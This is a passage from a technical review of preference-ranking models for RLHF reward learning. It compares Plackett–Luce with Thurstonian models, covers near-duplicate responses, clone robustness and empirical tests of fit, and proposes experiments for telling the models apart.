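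Xu and colleagues suggest converting choices from larger sets into pairs, but warn that this may have its own flaws. The conversion works here if people rank all the responses. If they only pick a favourite, the only pairs are between the winner and each loser. In the example, y₁ wins 30 such comparisons with y₃ for every 40 it loses, which gives the same wrong weight of 0.75. *From Preference Data to Personalization* used these winner–loser pairs. How much this affected its results depends on how alike the four responses were.

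### How alike sampled responses are

The argument against Plackett–Luce rests on three premises:

1. Response sets often contain near-duplicates, in uneven numbers.
2. An annotator who overrates one near-duplicate tends to overrate the others.
3. A Thurstonian model can learn these correlations from the available data.

There is good evidence that responses sampled for the same query resemble one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 responses from each of many language models to 100 open-ended queries and measured the similarity between their text embeddings. Random pairs of responses to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For responses from one model to one query, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. A sampling method designed to increase variety still left 61% of pairs above 0.8. Taking responses from different models helped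 only a little, and the average similarity between two models' responses was still between 0.71 and 0.82.

Similar responses bias the rewards only when some pairs are more alike than others, though, as in a set with three versions of one idea and one version of another. If all the responses in a set are equally alike, their errors share one correlation, which only changes the scale of the rewards. Jiang and colleagues give an example of how uneven sets could arise. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the responses formed two clusters, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. If 80% of responses used the river metaphor, 59% of random sets of four would contain both metaphors, and on average two-thirds of the responses in those sets would use the river.

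This unevenness would not average out over many prompts, because the duplicated responses are the kind the language model usually writes. Training on top choices would bias the reward model against these responses, while training on full rankings would bias it towards them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, describes near-duplicates as a natural result of sampling from a model that concentrates on a few kinds of answer. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

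The measurements by Jiang and colleagues cover only open-ended queries. On a factual question, an annotator who notices that one of two similar answers is wrong won't treat them as duplicates.

### Shared content or differing annotators

Near-duplicates cause these errors only if people judge them alike. Cai and Zheng describe two ways to treat exact copies. Under Plackett–Luce, each copy's utility gets independent random noise, so extra copies give a response more chances to come first. In a population where each person has a fixed ranking, or in a model with correlated normal utilities, all the copies share one utility, so extra copies make no difference.

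The right treatment depends on the source of the errors. Lapses of attention, such as skipping a paragraph, can be independent even for identical texts. When they are, it is reasonable to count each copy separately, as Plackett–Luce does. Errors are correlated when an annotator doubts a claim that two responses share or dislikes their style.

An annotator's doubt about one claim has the same effect on a single ranking as a lasting dislike of a style. Annotator factors can capture only the dislike, because the doubt does not carry over to other prompts. The model has to predict the doubt from the text.

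Existing data suggest that both lasting tastes and passing errors matter. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each pair of responses and found that they often disagreed, which could come from differing tastes or from carelessness. But lasting tastes can't explain why people in the three-day retest reversed 41% of their slight preferences.

Developers who collect full rankings could check for correlation directly by counting how often near-duplicates are ranked next to each other. If K responses have equal rewards and independent errors of equal variance, two given responses are adjacent with probability 2/K, which is 67% for three responses and 22% for nine. If the errors for "cat" and "feline" have a correlation of 0.8, their probability of being adjacent in a set of three rises from 67% to 86%. A fair test would compare near-duplicates with unrelated responses of similar reward, because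 similar rewards also bring responses closer together in a ranking.

### Whether a learned covariance matrix would help

If we know the correlation, a Thurstonian model can correct much of the bias. In the example with 60% support for y₁ and y₂, setting their correlation to 0.8 and fitting top choices gives y₁ a 53% chance of beating y₃. This is still too low, but it puts y₁ and y₃ in the right order. The support needed for y₁ to rank above y₃ falls from 66.7% to 57.2%.

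Top choices from one set can't determine the correlation, because many combinations of rewards and correlations produce the same three percentages. Full rankings contain the missing evidence. In the example, y₃ never comes second, which pushes the estimated correlation towards 1 and the estimated chance that y₁ beats y₃ towards the correct 60%. A Plackett–Luce mixture can also represent this pattern.

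But evidence from one set has to carry over to others. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that estimating every entry of the covariance matrix Σ to within ε requires each pair of items to appear together in a number of observations proportional to 1/ε². Most pairs of responses appear together only once, so their correlation has to be estimated from the text, which works only if similar texts have similar errors.

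Film ratings provide some evidence that learned correlations can pick up similarity when many people rate the same items. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fitted a correlated normal model to Netflix ratings and found a correlation of 0.56 between *Spider-Man* and its sequel, and 0.66 between two films in the *Lord of the Rings* series. They did not set up the model to treat sequels alike.

The effect on predictions was smaller. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues gave each model a person's ranking of four items and tested how well it predicted which of two others the person would prefer. On one sushi dataset, the correlated model trained on choices from sets of three was right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the logit model. On a dataset of jokes, both scored 61%. The researchers also ran six tests in which text embeddings described the films, which is closer to what a reward model would need.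 In each test, the two models had the same median accuracy to the nearest percentage point.

Accuracy on pairs may understate the correlated model's benefit for sets with duplicates. In another test, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used the models to choose a menu of two kinds of sushi. The logit model's menu was fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to much the same people. The correlated model's menu was tuna and sea urchin, and more people found their favourite on it.

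Another option is to estimate correlations between the language models that wrote the responses, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* does. In the Oppenheimer experiment, a high correlation between answers from the same model would have captured most of the duplication. This approach would not help when all the responses come from one model, as they often do when developers collect new data.

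### Clone robustness

Comparing responses in pairs gave the right answer with two kinds of response, but it can fail with three. Suppose 60% of people rank A, B, C in that order, 30% rank B, C, A, and 10% rank C, A, B. A beats B 70% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. On average, A wins 65% of its comparisons and B wins 60%. If we add an exact copy of C, A's average falls to 63% and B's rises to 70%, because B beats C more often than A does.

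These averages matter because the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by their average win rate if people compare every pair equally often and each response has its own free reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought this result to RLHF. The ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. In the example, copying C therefore moves B above A, although nobody has changed their mind and 60% of people put A first. InstructGPT's split-pair loss has the same weakness because a full ranking contains every pair.

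This can't happen if everyone's choices follow a single Bradley–Terry model, because any response A that beats B more often than not would also do better than B against C. It can happen only if people differ in taste and those differences show in comparisons with a third kind of response.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn this concern into a definition. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two effects:

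- The two near-copies receive rewards within δ of each other.
- No existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

The definition assumes enough data to know how often each response beats every other response. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard pairwise loss, with a small penalty on large rewards, does not satisfy the definition.

Their remedy gives each response a weight q_i that reflects how unusual it is. Think of all possible responses as points in a space of embeddings. The weight q_i is the share of that space that lies closer to response i than to any other response in the set. The loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses:

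$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i \neq j} q_i\, q_j\, P(i \succ j)\log\sigma(r_i - r_j) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i q_i\, r_i^2$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. A near-copy takes most of its weight from the response it resembles, so the total weight on that kind of response barely changes. In the example with A, B and C, two copies of C would share C's original weight, and A would stay ahead of B. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones if each person's rewards change only gradually with distance in the space.

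Procaccia and colleagues tried the standard and weighted losses on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard loss, but the averages stayed roughly the same under the weighted loss. They present this as an illustration and say that it doesn't show how common near-duplicates are in practice.

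The guarantee also depends on the chosen embedding, distance and space of possible responses, as Halpern and colleagues point out. If the embedding puts a correct answer close to an incorrect one, the two will share one weight when each should have a full weight of its own. A kernel for Σ has the same problem.

We could use the same weights to correct top-choice data by multiplying each response's softmax weight by q_i. In the example with y₁, y₂ and y₃, the duplicates would each have q = 1/4, and y₃ would have q = 1/2. The fitted weight of y₁ relative to y₃ would then be (0.3/0.4) × 2 = 1.5, which is correct. Applying this correction at each pick of a full ranking would increase the error. If we recalculated the weights after each pick, the predicted chance that y₁ beats y₃ would rise from 67% to 75%, because the weights remove the penalty for split votes. That penalty had partly offset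 the double counting of y₃'s defeats.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose replacing the single reward with a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise votes. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it, so it would pick A in the example however many copies of C we added. Exact copies don't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

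## Which model fits human rankings better

So far, most of the evidence against Plackett–Luce has come from constructed examples. Researchers have also fitted it and Thurstonian models to real human rankings, and the Thurstonian models, which assume normal errors, have usually fitted better. But in most of these comparisons the Thurstonian models also had more parameters, so their better fit doesn't show that people's errors are normal.

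### Sushi, sliding puzzles and dots

Mao and colleagues compared the models on three collections of human rankings. In the first, 5,000 restaurant customers in Japan each ranked the same ten kinds of sushi, and their rankings differ mainly because of taste. In the other two, which had a correct order, people ranked either four sliding puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them or four pictures by the number of dots. Each of these two tasks had 160 sets at four levels of difficulty, and about 20 people ranked each set, for 3,200 rankings per task.

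The researchers fitted each model to the full rankings, then compared its predictions with how often people ranked one item above another. On the sushi data, Plackett–Luce made clear errors, while the normal model closely matched the observed frequencies. The normal model's fitted variances were also plausible. Sea urchin, which people tend to love or hate, had the largest variance, and tuna roll the smallest. The normal model also came closest on the puzzles and the dots.

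However, this normal model was Case III, in which every item has its own variance. For ten kinds of sushi it has 18 free parameters, while Plackett–Luce has nine. Mao and colleagues attribute Plackett–Luce's poor fit to its fixed variance, a limit they say all random utility models with one parameter per item share. In such a model, raising an item's reward improves its chances against every other item, so the model can't make one item's comparisons less predictable than the others'. Case V would have the same problem. The study is good evidence that a model of sushi preferences needs unequal variances, but it doesn't test whether the errors are normal. It doesn't test correlation either, because both models had independent errors.

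The measure of fit may also have put Plackett–Luce at a disadvantage. When a model is wrong, maximizing its full-ranking likelihood doesn't generally reproduce the pairwise frequencies, as the example of the polarizing response showed. Fitting Plackett–Luce to the rankings split into pairs might have matched those frequencies more closely.

The variances were more uniform for the puzzles and dots than for sushi. If the same holds for chatbot responses, equal variances would be a better assumption for questions with a right answer than for matters of taste. But each fit pooled 40 sets of the same difficulty, so each "item" was 40 different puzzles or pictures, and its variance may partly reflect differences among them.

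### Likelihoods on held-out rankings

*Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) had already compared the two models by likelihood, using the sushi data and 280 votes from a 15-candidate election in which voters ranked only some of the candidates. The paper fitted both models to random samples of 10 to 50 rankings and tested them on 100 others. The table shows the normal model's advantage for samples of 50, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

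| | Sushi | Election |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in log-likelihood, 50 fitted rankings | 22.6 ± 6.3 | 44.8 ± 15.8 |
| Gain in log-likelihood, 100 held-out rankings | 40.1 ± 5.1 | 87.4 ± 30.5 |
| Difference in BIC (negative favours normal) | −6.1 ± 12.6 | −50.5 ± 31.6 |

On the held-out sushi rankings, the gain is 0.40 per ranking, so the normal model typically gave the observed order about 1.5 times the probability that Plackett–Luce did. With samples of only ten rankings, the results varied too much to favour either model.

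BIC and AIC are scores that penalise a model for extra parameters. By BIC, the normal model's advantage was not statistically significant on either dataset. Azari Soufiani and colleagues report significant advantages by AIC, of 35.2 for sushi and 79.6 for the election, but they seem to have used too small a penalty. AIC should add 2 for each extra parameter, or 20 for ten extra variances, but the published sushi figure implies a penalty of only 10. With the usual penalty, the advantages fall to about 25 and 60, each about two standard deviations from zero. Held-out likelihood is better evidence because it needs no penalty for extra parameters.

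These normal models also had a free variance for each item, so the comparison has the same confound. Fixing the variances would have been fairer, and it was feasible. In the same paper, Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that the normal model's log-likelihood is concave when the variances are fixed, so fitting it finds the global maximum. They fixed the variances in other experiments, but not in the comparison with Plackett–Luce.

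There is less evidence on whether allowing for correlation improves the fit. In the sushi test by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, the correlated normal model did only slightly better than the logit model.

### Are lower ranks noisier?

Economists call the Plackett–Luce likelihood the rank-ordered logit. The reward is usually a weighted sum of an item's attributes, such as price and quality. If the model is right, fitting it to first places alone should give the same weights as fitting it to whole rankings, apart from sampling error. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, report that studies since 1982 have often found that the weights differ by more than sampling error. They credit Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, with observing that the weights often shrink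 towards zero as each lower place is added to the fit.

The usual explanation is that people find it harder to rank the options they like less, so the lower places contain more noise. To allow for this, economists multiply the rewards by a separate scale μ_k at each place:

$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{\exp(\mu_k\, r_{(k)})}{\sum_{j \ge k} \exp(\mu_k\, r_{(j)})}, \qquad \mu_1 = 1$$

A value of μ_2 below 1 means that second picks are noisier than first picks. If the scales differ, the model is no longer a random utility model in which one set of utilities produces the whole ranking. Yan and Yoo point out that no error distribution produces such a model, so it needs a different account of ranking, in which people form new impressions for each pick.

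Yan and Yoo show that the weights can also shrink when people rank with perfect consistency, if their errors don't follow a Gumbel distribution. In one example, three items have rewards of 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and the errors are normal with the same variance as the standard Gumbel. The table shows what Plackett–Luce would estimate from unlimited data.

| Item | True reward | Estimate from top choices | Estimate from full rankings |
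|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2.22 | 2.33 | 1.97 |
| Middle | 1.11 | 1.30 | 0.95 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top-choice estimates differ from the true rewards, but they reproduce the probability that each item comes first. The full-ranking estimates don't reproduce these probabilities, and put the worst item first 9.3% of the time instead of the true 6.7%.

In the same example, every person sorts one set of utilities without any mistakes, but second picks would still appear noisier than first picks. When the best item comes first, the middle item beats the worst one with log odds of about 0.86, while the top-choice estimates predict 1.30. The ratio is 0.66, and it is almost the same whichever item comes first. An economist who estimated μ_2 would therefore get about 0.66 and might conclude that second picks were one and a half times as noisy as first picks.

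This happens because the other items' utilities must be lower than the winner's. With Gumbel errors, this limit doesn't affect the order of the remaining items. With normal errors, it rules out more of the cases in which the middle item would have easily beaten the worst one, which brings their contest closer to even.

Transport researchers Nair, Bhat and colleagues compared the two models in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*. They tested rank-ordered logit and rank-ordered probit, its counterpart with normally distributed errors, on simulated data and two real datasets. They conclude that the probit model makes better use of rankings, and that the shrinking weights may come from the logit model's error distribution rather than the difficulty of ranking. They knew of only one earlier study that had applied rank-ordered probit to rankings from a survey of this kind.

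Nair and colleagues also add a scale for each place to the probit model, which helps to separate the two explanations. For place k, they divide the probability of the ranking's first k places by the probability of its first k − 1 places, with the rewards in both multiplied by μ_k. If the scales fall below 1 in the logit model but stay near 1 in the probit model, normal errors are enough to explain the shrinkage. If they fall in both, people may be less careful when ranking the lower places.

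Unequal variances, correlated errors and differences in taste can also make the estimates depend on how many places the fit includes. They can even make the estimates grow, as in the example with two near-duplicates. A change in the estimates is therefore a sign that Plackett–Luce is wrong, but it doesn't show which assumption has failed.

### Comparisons of chatbots

There seems to be no direct comparison of the two families on human rankings of three or more language model responses, at least among papers since mid-2024, but several papers compare the two families on pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives a logistic and a normal version of the reward model's likelihood from different assumptions about annotators. It notes that the logistic curve became the usual choice for rating players because it fitted better and was easier to work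 with.

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) tested both versions on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots. The study fitted each model to half of the comparisons and measured how far its predictions were from the other half, repeating this over different random splits. If a model were correct, this gap would exceed the test's threshold in 5% of splits. It did so in about 10% of splits for small groups of chatbots and about 60% for 21 chatbots. The Case V model fitted well for groups of up to about nine.

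Bradley–Terry and Case V therefore fit well or poorly on much the same data, as we would expect with paired comparisons. Some of the misfit may come from the order of the replies rather than the error distributions the models assume. The test records which reply came first, but neither model accounts for position, so a preference for the first reply would count as a failure of both.

PRISM-X provides about 2,100 full rankings, though they rank whole conversations rather than single responses. It compared four versions of a language model: an ordinary one (Base), one fine-tuned on many people's preferences, one also adapted to the participant's own preferences, and one whose prompt described the participant.

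Kirk and colleagues analysed these rankings in three ways. Their main analysis used only the top choices. They then fitted a Plackett–Luce model to the trials without technical errors, and a rank-ordered logit to nearly all the trials, with controls for those errors. All three analyses led to the same conclusions about which models people preferred, but the estimates differ:

| Odds relative to Base | Top choices | Full rankings |
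|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| General fine-tuning | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Personalised prompt | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The gap in log odds between the most and least preferred versions falls 20%, from 0.75 to 0.60. If Plackett–Luce were right, both analyses would estimate the same gap. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the two estimates differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

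Case V predicts a decline of about this size. Suppose people rank four nearly equal items with normal errors of standard deviation 1. For each unit of true reward, Plackett–Luce then estimates 1.37 from top choices and 1.06 from full rankings, which is 23% less. The decline in PRISM-X could therefore have occurred without people growing careless towards the bottom of their rankings, though carelessness may have contributed. Normal errors don't explain the whole pattern, because the gap between Base and the personalised prompt grew slightly instead of shrinking. That may be chance, or Base's utility may have varied less from person to person.

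Kirk and colleagues released their data, so other researchers could fit Case V to these rankings. Every participant ranked the same four types of model, so they could also estimate a free covariance matrix with five parameters. But two of the types were personalised, and the prompted one came in two sizes with two kinds of prompt, so the estimated variances would partly reflect differences among the models themselves. The dataset may be just large enough to test the error distribution. If the errors are normal with equal variances, Case V should have a total log-likelihood about nine higher than Plackett–Luce, or roughly two standard errors. This calculation ignores that each person contributed up to four rankings.

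### When ratings and rankings disagree

If people had one stable utility for each response, their ratings would give the same order as their rankings. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this with responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. For 500 pairs of responses, one group of 13 people rated each response from 1 to 7, while another group of 13 chose the better of the two or called them equal. Four people judged each item. The ratings implied a different preference from the direct comparison in 58% of cases. GPT-3.5 judged a larger set of pairs in both ways, and the figure was 59.4%.

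These figures probably overstate how unstable people's preferences are. Both methods allowed ties, so each pair had three possible results. If the three were equally common, two unrelated sets of judgements would disagree 67% of the time. The ratings and the comparisons also came from different people, so the human figure includes disagreement between people. The two methods disagreed more often about responses that people judged to be close in quality.

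PRISM-X gives a newer figure for the same people judging the same conversations. Kirk and colleagues turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking they gave directly. The average Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.57. If there were no ties, about 21% of pairs would be reversed. The top choice was the same 68.8% of the time.

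So people are more consistent than the 2023 figure suggests, but rating and ranking are still not interchangeable. Rastogi and colleagues used a statistical test that makes almost no assumptions about how people choose, and similarly found that direct comparisons followed a different distribution from comparisons inferred from ratings.

Fresh noise in each judgement could explain some of the disagreement, and both families of models allow for that. But Bansal and colleagues also found that annotators' criteria changed with the task. They gave higher ratings to denser responses, but favoured accuracy when comparing two responses. The reward itself then depends on the task, and changing the error distribution would not remove that dependence. We therefore can't treat ratings as the true utilities when we test which ranking model is right.

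### How to test the models on responses

A useful experiment would change one assumption at a time. Researchers could test the error distribution alone by comparing Plackett–Luce with Thurstone's Case V, which has the same number of parameters. They could then test the effects of allowing unequal variances and correlation separately.

We can also estimate the shape of the errors instead of choosing between the two classical models. In the earlier description of Plackett–Luce as a race, each response has an exponential waiting time T. We can give T a gamma distribution instead. For a whole-number shape h, T is then the sum of h exponential waits. The utility, −log T, is still a reward plus an error whose distribution is the same for every response. With h = 1 the model is Plackett–Luce, and as h grows the errors approach the normal shape, with their skewness falling from 1.14 at h = 1 to 0.32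 at h = 10. Hal Stern proposed ranking models based on the gamma distribution in 1990. Estimating h adds only one parameter.

**Held-out likelihood** is the most direct measure of fit, but it needs many rankings. In Yan and Yoo's example with normal errors, the correct model gives a typical ranking only about 0.9% more probability than the best-fitting Plackett–Luce model. This advantage would reach two standard errors after about 850 rankings of the same three items. Researchers could adapt the design of Mao and colleagues' puzzle study by having 20 annotators rank four responses to each of 160 prompts, which would again give 3,200 rankings. They could hold out some annotators to test the ranking model, and some prompts to test whether the reward network can score new responses.

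A model can get average preferences across many people right and still predict individual rankings badly, so average results are a much weaker test. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the conversations while playing the role of each participant. The Plackett–Luce parameters from these simulated rankings had a 0.99 correlation with those from the human rankings. Yet GPT-4o identified the participant's favourite only 40.1% of the time, while people's own ratings and rankings agreed 68.8% of the time.

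**Changing the size of the response set** makes the models' predictions diverge more. In the earlier example, where response A beats each of eight equally good rivals 90% of the time, Plackett–Luce and Case V differ by ten percentage points on how often A comes first. If we knew the 90% exactly, about 90 choices from all nine responses would separate the predictions by two standard errors. But if the true figure were 91%, the Plackett–Luce prediction would rise by nearly three percentage points, so most of the effort should go into measuring how often A wins each pair.

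Pairwise comparisons can also show whether people are careless at the lower ranks. Researchers could take two responses that usually rank near the bottom and ask other annotators to compare only those two. Under any random utility model, the better one should win this comparison as often as it ranks above the other in the full rankings. If its lead is smaller in the rankings, either people are judging the lower places less carefully or the other responses are affecting how they judge these two. Normally distributed errors alone would not produce this difference.

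Another check would be to have half the annotators rank from best to worst and the other half from worst to best. The starting point should affect the rankings if people make a series of independent Plackett–Luce picks, but not if they form all their utilities first and then sort them. Fatigue would also be recognisable, because the noise would move from the worst responses to the best ones when people start with the worst.

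Developers ultimately care about **the quality of the trained language model**, but it is a poor test of the ranking model. Two reward models can assign different probabilities to rankings and still choose the same best response. The effects of training settings can also be mistaken for effects of the assumed error distribution. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) compares the logistic and normal curves in DPO training on pairs. When two responses have about equal scores, the normal loss has a steeper gradient for the same β, by a factor of √(8/π), or about 1.6. Switching curves without adjusting the settings therefore also changes how fast the model learns. A fair comparison would tune β and the learning rate separately for each version.

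The results also depend on how people judge the responses. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several Alpaca responses. When people compared the chosen responses directly with another model's, the comparison-trained reward model improved Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained one improved it by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the improvements were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

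Length can distort the comparison as well. In PRISM-X, each additional 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied the odds that people would choose it by 1.57. If one ranking model produced a language model that wrote longer answers, people might prefer that language model for its length alone. Researchers would need to compare answers of similar length, using both ratings and rankings.
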